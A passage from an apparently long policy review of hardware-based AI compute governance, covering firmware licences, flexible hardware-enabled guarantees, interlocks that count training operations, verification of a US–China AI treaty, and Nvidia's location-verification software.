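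Practice with firmware would be most valuable for key management. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is in effect the governing authority. Under the firmware scheme, a manufacturer can replace the regulator's public key with an update if somebody steals the private key or governments decide to share control differently, but a public key wired into the off-switch lasts as long as the chip. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. Regulators could test these arrangements in firmware, where mistakes can be fixed, before designers build them permanently into chips.

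Both designs could rest on almost the same legal basis, but it does not exist yet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the pending bill of that name, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the wording it cites only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. Either way, the bill would not require anyone to install an operating licence, and Representative Bill Foster plans separate legislation on licensing.

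More of the firmware system could be reused for the off-switch if it worked like the fallback that Petrie's 2024 paper describes for chips without enough protected memory. In the fallback, the chip generates a request containing random data each time it starts, and the regulator signs that request. This is much closer to the exchange used in the off-switch. A regulator planning to move to the off-switch could require the fallback on every chip and build the two-way service early, although operators would then depend on a reply from the regulator at each restart.

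### Whether the firmware could delay the off-switch

Petrie argues that the firmware would speed up the move to better hardware because the laws and the approval process would already be in place. This is convincing for the administrative work, but the firmware would not shorten chip design, for which he cites an estimate of two to four years. It would cause no delay if designers started on the security blocks while others wrote the firmware, but if governments waited for the results of a two-year firmware trial before commissioning the blocks, the blocks would arrive two years later. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Petrie, argue that research on such mechanisms cannot be purely reactive because hardware takes so long to reach production.

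The incentives are more worrying. Petrie suggests that governments could relax export controls on chips with the firmware licence if a bug bounty programme found no significant flaws. A manufacturer that regained its export market this way would have little commercial reason to add 10,000 security blocks to its next chip, and it could cite the bounty result as proof that they were unnecessary. That result would be weak evidence, because Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend, far more than bounty hunters are likely to have.

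*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats firmware licensing as an imperfect supplement to export controls that can become stronger as the underlying hardware does. That is a reasonable way to use it, but the paper doesn't specify when firmware alone would stop being good enough. A government could decide this in advance by accepting firmware licences for current chips and requiring a built-in check from a named future generation onward. Manufacturers would then know that they could sell chips with only firmware licensing for just a few more years.

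## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie's firmware licence and off-switch each enforce only one rule, that a chip must have a current licence to run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious device that could check many different rules, which authorised parties could change while the chips were in use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version based on an idea of David Dalrymple, a co-author then at ARIA. ARIA commissioned a fuller report in three parts, which came out in April 2025. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), gives an overview. The second, by Petrie and Aarne, studies the four places where a check can be placed.

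Petrie and Aarne wanted the device to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and Petrie and Aarne thought that developers might still be using the hardware in them after 2030, so a guarantee that arrived late would miss those chips.

### A small processor in a sealed housing

A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, monitors what goes in and out, checks it against a set of rules and signs a statement of the result. The secure enclosure is a housing that protects the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor from tampering. In the full design, the device wipes its secret keys if the enclosure is breached, and can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses on the chip.

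If a developer had to show that it used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, the guarantee processors on all its accelerators would combine their counts and sign one statement that the total was below the limit. The regulator would not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design. The same hardware could confirm roughly where a chip is, certify that a model passed a safety test, or encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved chips. Owners could use the hardware only to prove claims to others, or it could block any computation that broke its rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set those rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a large group of states.

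Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, divides control between the owner and the government. Information security aims to protect confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody can alter it) and availability (nobody can stop you from using your computer). Under his definition, the owner keeps confidentiality and integrity whatever later firmware does. The government can restrict availability, but only through published policies. He also wants every function to work in a data centre that can receive data but physically cannot send any out. These conditions would rule out a back door like the one in the Clipper chip.

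Owners would want proof of this, which is one reason to use a separate guarantee processor. Publishing an accelerator's full design would give away trade secrets, but a small, simple processor could be open source. Outsiders could then compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

The guarantees cover computations, not their purposes. Petrie and colleagues point out that the device cannot detect whether a user searching a computer system for flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

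The enclosure is probably the harder part to build. In April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. IBM and Private Machines made them, and nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. None of them had to cool a chip like Nvidia's B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

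Repairs also make it difficult to keep a rack sealed. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, equivalent to about one every 26 days for a rack of 72. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If one in ten interruptions required replacing a part, staff would have to open a sealed rack every eight or nine months, and each opening would be a chance to tamper. Operators could instead seal spare accelerators inside the rack, or seal each chip separately, but separate enclosures take longer to design because they have to fit the chip closely.

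### What each route can measure

The four ways to modify an accelerator differ in how much of its work a check can observe and how easily its owner could falsify those observations.

| Route | Data available to the check | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code and data that the host computer loads, plus the operator's logs | The operator can run other software without the check | Early products exist |
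| Firmware | Internal state of the chip | Outsiders struggle to confirm what a proprietary chip is doing | Soon after the manufacturer agrees |
| Retrofitted hardware | Network traffic, power use and possibly memory | The owner may separate the part from the accelerator | Two to four years if integration is easy |
| Integrated hardware | Potentially all of the above, from inside the chip | Every designer has to cooperate years in advance | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

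A firmware check could observe nearly as much as a purpose-built circuit. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small programmable processors on each GPU, and some of them run a management system that can access everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust a firmware check, because it would share a complex, closed chip with the manufacturer's own code.

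A retrofitted part could read the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia already allows for other companies' devices. The readings would pass through several components, and a capable owner might falsify them. Two of the early steps also conflict, because Nvidia's confidential computing, the basis of the software route, blocked outside devices from reading memory in this way in April 2025. A data centre that adopted the software check would therefore make the hardware check harder to add. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia might have to lift the block anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

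Other measurements are cruder but harder to fake. A sensor on the power supply can't show which model a chip is training, but an owner would probably have to alter the hardware to falsify its readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several sources, so that anyone cheating has to keep all of them consistent.

### Why the network card is the preferred middle step

In Nvidia's NVL72, the accelerators inside a rack exchange data over internal links, and network interface cards carry data between racks. That traffic matters because a single accelerator mostly multiplies matrices, which looks much the same whatever the wider project is.

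Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor on this path an "interlock". It can record or stop traffic and control which accelerators work together. The operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor then creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the approved recipients. An accelerator outside the approved group could not read the data it received, so a regulator could limit a cluster's size without inspecting the cables.

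Encrypting traffic at this point also takes little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighbouring accelerators and 11% for the chip's main memory. Modern network cards already contain encryption circuits and general-purpose processors.

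The interlock appeals to outsiders mainly because it can treat the accelerator as a black box. A network card maker would not need Nvidia's internal designs and could adapt its card to another firm's accelerator. Amazon's Nitro cards already handle security tasks that its servers would otherwise perform. A server's plug-in management module would be even easier to replace, but it sits off the main data path, so an owner could falsify its readings more easily.

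A network card cannot observe traffic inside a rack, because that traffic never reaches it. This matters little for the largest training runs. Even if each of 72 accelerators continuously performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, a generous assumption, they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But one rack can still run a finished model or make smaller changes to it. Enforcing rules on those activities would require access to the accelerator's memory or its internal links.

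Third parties could build the card, but they could not install it on their own. The largest cloud companies have their own network hardware and their own ways of configuring clusters, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these to be possible but costly. They suggest operators would tolerate added costs of roughly 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the device, and 20% with strong political backing. The interlock's makers would also have to redesign it regularly to keep up with network speeds.

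### Counting the operations in a training run

Regulators often use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of a model's capabilities. A developer could hide a large run by describing it as several unrelated small ones. Petrie and Aarne propose preventing this with interlocks that attach a record of past computation to the data.

Each interlock starts its own count at zero and keeps a list of counts from other accelerators. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches the whole list. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list and, where both lists include the same accelerator, keeps the higher number.

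Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If each interlock kept a separate entry for each accelerator, A's list would have 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

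A developer might also stop a run just below the limit, copy out the partly trained model and load it again as new data with a count of zero. To prevent this, the interlock could require an auditor's signed statement about where incoming data came from, or proof that the data had existed for several months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the waits between them would total more than two years. The wait would also delay honest developers who wanted to train on recent data, so in practice the interlock would rely heavily on auditors.

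### How long the old chips would matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with integrated hardware, older chips would stop being useful for frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. They guess that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. To this they add 2.7 to 3.9 years, which is how long research by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests an older generation of chips remains useful for frontier development after its successor launches. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, older chips would drop out of frontier work between mid-2030 and late 2034.

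For the second part, suppose that every new chip has the guarantee from a certain date and that all the old chips stay in use. If installed compute doubles every T months, the total after t months is 2^(t/T) times the starting amount. The old chips still provide the starting amount, so their share is 2^(−t/T) and the governed share is 1 − 2^(−t/T).

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited Epoch AI's figure that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. The pace may have changed since then, so the table includes faster and slower rates.

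| Doubling time | Governed share after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 20 months | 34% | 56% | 71% |

With a doubling time of 10 months, Epoch's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years corresponds to a governed share of 89% to 96%. This share depends heavily on continued growth, because a slowdown would keep the old chips relevant for longer. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the exponential trend can last far beyond 2030, because data centres would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

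The percentages can also be falsely reassuring, because the old chips' share shrinks while their computing power stays the same. Delays in the design stage increase the amount of computing power left ungoverned. At the 10-month doubling rate, installed compute grows 2.3 times in one year and 28 times in four, so a four-year design period would leave about twelve times as much ungoverned compute as a one-year period. If training methods became more efficient, the old chips could also train more capable models each year.

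If owners retrofitted half of the old chips with a guarantee, the ungoverned share would halve at once. At the 10-month doubling rate, the same reduction would otherwise take ten months. Retrofitting three-quarters of the old chips would be equivalent to waiting twenty months. This is the most favourable case, because retrofitted chips would have weaker protection than new ones. The calculation also covers only chips whose makers accept the requirement.

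### What a third party would have to build

Petrie and Aarne set out a four-project roadmap for a $10 million to $100 million research effort outside the chip companies.

| Project | Main result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested way to add seals, sensors or cameras to existing servers | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards and an open-source circuit design | 12–44 |
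| Record of the computation | A language for describing workloads and methods of verifying the descriptions | About 24 |
| Automated checks | Programs that decide whether a workload complies with a rule | 14 or more |

The estimates total 52 to 92 person-years, although those for the enclosure and the automated checks could grow. If a person-year costs $300,000, labour would cost $16 million to $28 million. That would leave most of a $100 million budget for manufacturing and testing chips, and for integrating the four results, a task with no labour estimate of its own.

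The American think tank IFP proposed a similar effort, a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG report, so the proposal is not an independent check on the estimate. The programme would end with a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would then take over. IFP recommends a dedicated team or a coordinated government programme, arguing that scattered academic grants would produce slow work with little relevance to frontier hardware.

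Petrie and Aarne think deployment could follow within two to four years if integration proves easy. An effort that began the day their report came out would have finished between April 2027 and April 2029, so meeting the 2027 goal required immediate funding and almost no setbacks. If integration proves difficult, deployment would have to wait until designers include the device in a new generation of accelerators.

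AI tools could shorten some of this work. At least 38 of the person-years go to the record of the computation and the automated checks, which are mostly programming and mathematics. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming assistance will cut the cost of keeping verification methods up to date. Dalrymple expects it to make formal verification, the mathematical proof that software has no exploitable bugs, much cheaper. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical attack, which would still require engineers to build enclosures and experts to try to break them.

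### Moving software checks to later hardware

The easiest check to start with is a manual audit. The developer keeps a log of its work, the hardware stores a fingerprint of the computer's memory at random moments, and the developer later gives auditors files that match the fingerprints. The audit could take skilled engineers a long time and exposes the developer's methods.

Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend that the ambitious part of the research focus on a "compute graph", a record of each operation and where its inputs came from. The developer's software would declare the operations as they happened, and a program would examine the record, for example to count the linked accelerators or to detect reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Because that program needs only the record, it could run on an ordinary host computer today and on a network card or a circuit in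 the accelerator later, provided the later hardware produced the same information.

Better hardware would make the record more credible. A check on the host computer relies on the assumption that the accelerator performed the declared operations. A guarantee processor could test this assumption by repeating a random sample of the operations and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, so it could recheck roughly one operation in 192. If the operations were of similar size and the sample was unpredictable, a developer who falsified one operation would almost certainly escape detection, but one who falsified 500 would have only a 7% chance of doing so.

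Other software checks would transfer less well to later hardware. A program could try to recognise forbidden work from patterns in power use, memory and network traffic, without any declaration from the developer. Its rules might have to stay secret, because a developer who knew them could adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Secrecy would conflict with the open design meant to make the later hardware trustworthy to foreign governments.

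Tests on a few servers would also miss problems of scale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes per second to the compute graph, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second. That is too much for each device to keep a full copy of the graph, so the checks would have to work on summaries or divide the analysis between devices. The counting method above does this, but many other rules do not yet have a similar method. A software trial would be better preparation for later hardware if it used large clusters early.

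### Updates that several parties must approve

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. In a "k of n" scheme, the device stores a list of n parties and their public keys. It checks each signature on an update, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures. If the scheme required three signatures out of five, a thief would have to steal three keys to install unauthorised rules, and the remaining parties could still approve updates if two were absent.

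Because the rules can be updated, governments don't have to settle them when they approve the hardware, which limits lock-in. They could begin with a simple limit on training runs and replace it when it no longer fitted the technology. Small adjustments could require fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. Dalrymple sees this as a way for one government to start the scheme and share control with others later, without new chips. The first government would still have to consent.

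Requiring more signatures makes any update easier to block, including one that repairs a security flaw. If three of five parties must sign, it takes three refusals to block an update. If all five must sign, it takes only one. A high threshold protects owners from excessive new restrictions, but it also makes a bad rule harder to remove.

Owners might not install an update they disliked. This is acceptable for a device that only produces evidence, because its signed statement shows which version of the rules it used. To enforce a new rule, governments would need something like an expiring licence that requires a recent version. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update about every three months, while Dalrymple wants the device to be able to receive new policies every ten minutes so that governments could respond to emergencies. The faster schedule would make operators depend on an almost continuous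 supply of signed messages.

Compulsory updates could allow governments to add ever stricter rules. The 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues would let every chip return to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a maximum cluster size. Dalrymple suggests that some updates could permanently rule out certain future restrictions. Both ideas would reassure owners by making part of the system impossible to change. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that no one could repair a security flaw in the permanent rules without the owners' cooperation.

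Updates also cannot strengthen an enclosure or give a network card access to data that does not pass through it. Operators can replace the card separately from the accelerator, which is an advantage over a circuit inside the accelerator. The regular redesigns that make the card expensive would also let engineers correct its hardware.

### Prototypes and funding

The August 2024 proposal mentioned work on a proof of concept. Its builders used off-the-shelf components and open-source designs, and expected each unit to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They wanted to give other researchers something to improve, and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype that used detailed power measurements also existed. Both are useful for testing how a guarantee processor collects and checks data, but they provide little evidence about whether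 an enclosure could resist an attack by a state or whether an interlock could handle a frontier training run.

Private donors have paid for some of the early research through a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round. The round's funders were Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund asked for work that would show the devices were feasible and bring them closer to use, and cited the RAND and CNAS reports for examples of similar mechanisms. One grant from the round gave $564,000 to a project at a company called Earendil (Longterm Wiki, *General support of Standards Infrastructure Project*).

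A larger sum may come from Longview Philanthropy, which expects to award between $2 million and $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. The request covers prototypes, retrofittable enclosures, red-teaming and a research organisation dedicated to building flexHEGs, but also other mechanisms such as location verification. If Longview gave the full $10 million to flexHEGs, and none of it overlapped with the $4 million that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* counted for such projects, the field would have $14 million. That is just above the minimum that Petrie and Aarne suggested and less than half of what IFP requested.

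The software route has better prospects because companies will pay for it. Google Cloud offers confidential computing on machines with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt data moving between the main processor and the GPU. The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security used existing confidential-computing hardware to show how a developer could lease a valuable model to a customer it did not trust. Commercial demand might eventually help the enclosure too, since AI companies want to protect their models from thieves with physical access to the machines. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas discussed physical protection for computing hardware and named flexHEGs as a case where it matters.

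Petrie and colleagues had hoped that export policy would add to this demand. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the American government announced in January 2025, would have required strict security from 2026 in some foreign data centres that hosted controlled models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the framework. This weakened the incentive but did not remove it, because other American export controls on AI chips stayed in force. If a three-year programme like IFP's started in October 2026, it would deliver its prototype in late 2029, two years after Petrie and Aarne's target date for having the finished device in large data centres.

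## Verifying a treaty between rivals: outside monitoring first, trusted chips later

An exporting government can require an operating licence or a location check without convincing the buyer's government that the check is trustworthy. A treaty to limit AI development, however, needs that government's consent. If the United States and China signed one, each would have to accept monitoring of its own data centres and believe the evidence from the other's.

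Three works examine how rivals could verify a treaty on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a November 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, covers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival states could come to trust the guarantee processor and its sealed enclosure.

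All three assume the opponent may be a state. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spends billions of dollars to get around the agreement. They want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long.

### What inspectors could do before new chips exist

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each measure would take to prepare.

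| Measure | What it could show | What the inspected side must allow | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | How many chips there are, and where | Visits to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups are not training one large model together | Checks on cables and network equipment | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings | That chips are still doing approved work | Sensors, and brief access to code | Under 2 years |
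| Rerunning samples of declared work | That a declared training run really happened | Use of its code and model in a jointly trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside an existing chip | That the chip follows agreed rules | Temporary access to the chip | About 2–3 years, including production and fitting |
| The same functions inside new chips | The same, with better security | A change to its chip designs | 3–5 years |

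Some of these measures are quick to introduce because they rely on inspectors instead of technology. An inspector who can read the code running on a cluster can recognise a large training run without new hardware, but would also see some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

Limiting the links between chips avoids this problem. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group running a finished model only has to send out text, while groups training a large model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model that each group calculates from its share of the data. If the model had a trillion parameters and the correction to each took two bytes, one exchange would be two terabytes. A link limited to one megabyte per second would need 23 days to send that, but could carry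 about 250,000 word fragments every second.

Better training methods could weaken this limit. If a method reduced the data a thousandfold, the same exchange would take 33 minutes. The limit could also block permitted work with images or video.

Power readings are easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as ordinary use of a model by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. They suggest that inspectors read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then come back only if the pattern changes.

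Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need the least preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three layers are network taps, power sensors and security features inside the chips. Some versions of the taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the last three layers until research makes substantial progress.

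*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that verifying compliance with rules for data centres could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort to build and install dedicated devices. Ansari also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they need a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

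Scher and Thiergart's estimates imply that if states had started large programmes in November 2024, secure processors would be on existing chips by late 2026 or 2027, and inside new ones between late 2027 and late 2029. Actual funding has been far smaller, so those dates are probably too early.

### Why one country's signature is not enough

Suppose an American data centre uses Nvidia chips whose firmware counts operations, and the American government sends China a signed report that no training run went over the treaty's limit. The signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, but not that the firmware counts correctly. The American government could order Nvidia to sign a version that reports false totals, and the signature on the report would still be valid.

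Moving the same chips to a Chinese data centre would not solve the problem. Washington might trust the firmware but would worry that people with access to the chips could tamper with them. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing hidden controls. If the chips were Chinese, Washington would have to rely on a rival's signature. A check that is good enough for export control can therefore be nearly useless in a treaty.

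Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. Commercial security features would be a poor permanent standard, because their designers work in a hurry and often tie the features to proprietary systems that other manufacturers cannot copy. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan would avoid most of these problems, but experts can miss a deliberate weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards.

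A joint design would make this harder, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the enclosure, since nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure.

If the two sides could not work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. The enclosure could have several layers from different makers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. This arrangement is better at preventing false reports than sabotage, because either side could design its processor to disagree and so lock the other's chips.

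Both sides would also need to know that factories had followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production, and that independent laboratories test every guarantee processor. Laboratories would also take apart or scan about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be 99% for 5,000 altered devices, but only 0.1% for a single device. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but not against theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

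Random delivery would also help, because a state that had arranged for a bad batch could not be sure of receiving it. But these checks need more development. Ansari cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues that describes its highest level of auditing, which includes destructive hardware tests, as not yet feasible.

A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), describes a gateway device that would record traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, for both sides to verify later. This approach does not rely on the chips and is simpler than fitting something to every server, but the design is only schematic, and the gateway could not directly observe work that stays inside the data centre.

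### Chips made before the treaty

When a treaty took effect, millions of existing chips would have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect it to find most of the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own them and keep them in large data centres. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips in person to confirm that the registered owners still had them and had not added them to an undeclared cluster. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt, as long as nobody stockpiled them.

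Aarne and Petrie hope owners could return some of the registered chips to be retrofitted. Retrofitting makes most sense for recent chips in large data centres, where one visit covers thousands of chips with years of use left. It would require temporary physical access and enough trusted devices, and it would not help with chips the census had missed.

Restricting the chips would be cheaper. Owners could keep using them in clusters below an agreed size limit, and inspectors would check that nobody had joined the clusters together. The rival states would have to renegotiate the limit repeatedly as training methods improved. Aarne and Petrie point out that no device could stop a state with its own chip factories from rejecting a new limit and producing unprotected chips.

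Retiring the chips would be the easiest option to verify, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power. But Scher and Thiergart consider a shutdown suitable mainly for emergencies or transitions, because it would stop valuable and possibly critical services. Permanent retirement is more reasonable for chips that are too old to be worth retrofitting and too scattered to inspect cheaply.

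None of this deals with undeclared chips. Suppose a state owns a million older chips and the census misses 2% of them. If each of those 20,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an older data-centre GPU, they could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than five months. Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could not rule out a secret government data centre. Detecting one would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

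A government might report chips as lost while moving them to a secret site. Refusing to renew operating licences would not stop older chips built without a licence check, so the treaty would depend most on inspections in its early years.

### What each side would learn and could lose

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification could begin informally, before any treaty. A company releasing a model could prove how much computing power it had used or which safety tests it had run. Developers who could see their rivals following the same norms would feel less pressure to break them, and the practice could grow into a formal agreement. If trusted devices were scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training.

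Outside monitoring could reduce some fears. Counting chips would show each side the size of the other's declared programme, and repeated visits would show whether chips were disappearing. As in the CNAS plan, the inspectors and ownership records would remain useful after better hardware arrived.

The risks depend on how much access inspectors have. Counting chips reveals the location and size of data centres. Camera footage might show what a cluster is doing as well as whether anyone has moved the chips. Access to code can reveal a model's design and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Scher and Thiergart write that, in a tense race between states, this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

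Trusted hardware is meant to reveal only whether a developer followed the rules, but it is the last stage of the roadmap. Until then, the most informative inspections are also the most intrusive, so states would have to reveal the most at the start, before they had built up trust. A programme that started by counting chips and limiting network links would be easier to accept than one that started by inspecting code.

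AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for starting with broad access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies and could read their internal messages, code and records of computer use. This would probably make a large violation hard to hide inside a declared company, and it requires no new chips. The main drawback is that each government's inspectors would learn the other country's research methods.

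The leading country would have more to lose if inspectors passed on its methods. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, such leaks could undo much of the security the treaty was supposed to provide.

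### How long early monitoring could last

Gan also studies how long a pause could hold if both countries stopped improving their AI models but their computing power kept doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. The leader would have less time to react, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

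These results rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, but they suggest a problem for a staged roadmap. Even with cheaper monitoring, the agreement in Gan's example would fail before the three to five years that Scher and Thiergart allow for new chips had passed. States would have to develop the hardware before the pause began or slow the growth of computing power during it. Aarne and Petrie think tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on total computing power.

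Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, allows more time. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually run software that let either country halt them. The six years between the agreement and the pause are long enough to develop that software and new chips, but the five-year pause would last longer than cooperation does in any of Gan's three examples.

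If the chips enforced rules that neither country could change alone, a country that found a way around the rules could refuse to sign a fix, leaving only the other country bound. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because a country that detected cheating could stop complying immediately.

The treaty's stability would depend on how large a lead a cheater could gain. Suppose a state values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If the race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and the cheater otherwise had a 75% chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement. If late detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie use similar probabilities to argue that even a modest fear of catastrophe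 could keep both sides in the agreement. The result would change if a state valued victory more highly.

Monitoring chips would also do little to restrict research, and better algorithms could make a permitted cluster dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban certain research as well as limit training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such a ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready to use.

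The two governments have only begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IFP recommends using the bilateral AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) expect something more limited, such as a system for reporting serious AI incidents. Such a system would put technical officials in contact but would not give them practice in inspecting data centres.

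### Two chip industries under one treaty

An export control is weaker when a rival has its own chip industry, but a treaty could still work if both sides installed the agreed device. The design with duplicate processors would even require each bloc to make one of the processors. According to Scher and Thiergart, such a processor can be much less powerful than an AI chip, so a country might be able to make it without the most advanced factories.

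Starting with outside monitoring would also give a rival less reason to avoid American chips, because inspectors can count any manufacturer's chips, and power meters and slow network links work on all of them. A treaty that relied on Nvidia's firmware would make the rival depend on an American company for evidence of its own compliance.

With independent production, each country could still start making chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen slowly enough for others to respond. They also suggest spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make AI chips alone. China would then have to give up its goal of self-sufficiency, and the United States would have to accept depending on Chinese suppliers.

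## Nvidia's location software, from optional tool to condition of sale

Enforcing export controls requires less evidence from a chip than verifying a treaty would, because the exporting government already trusts the manufacturer's signature and mainly wants to know whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Location verification can provide much of that evidence, and it is the part of CNAS's revised roadmap that has come closest to routine use. Nvidia announced an optional monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool.

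### What a delay can prove

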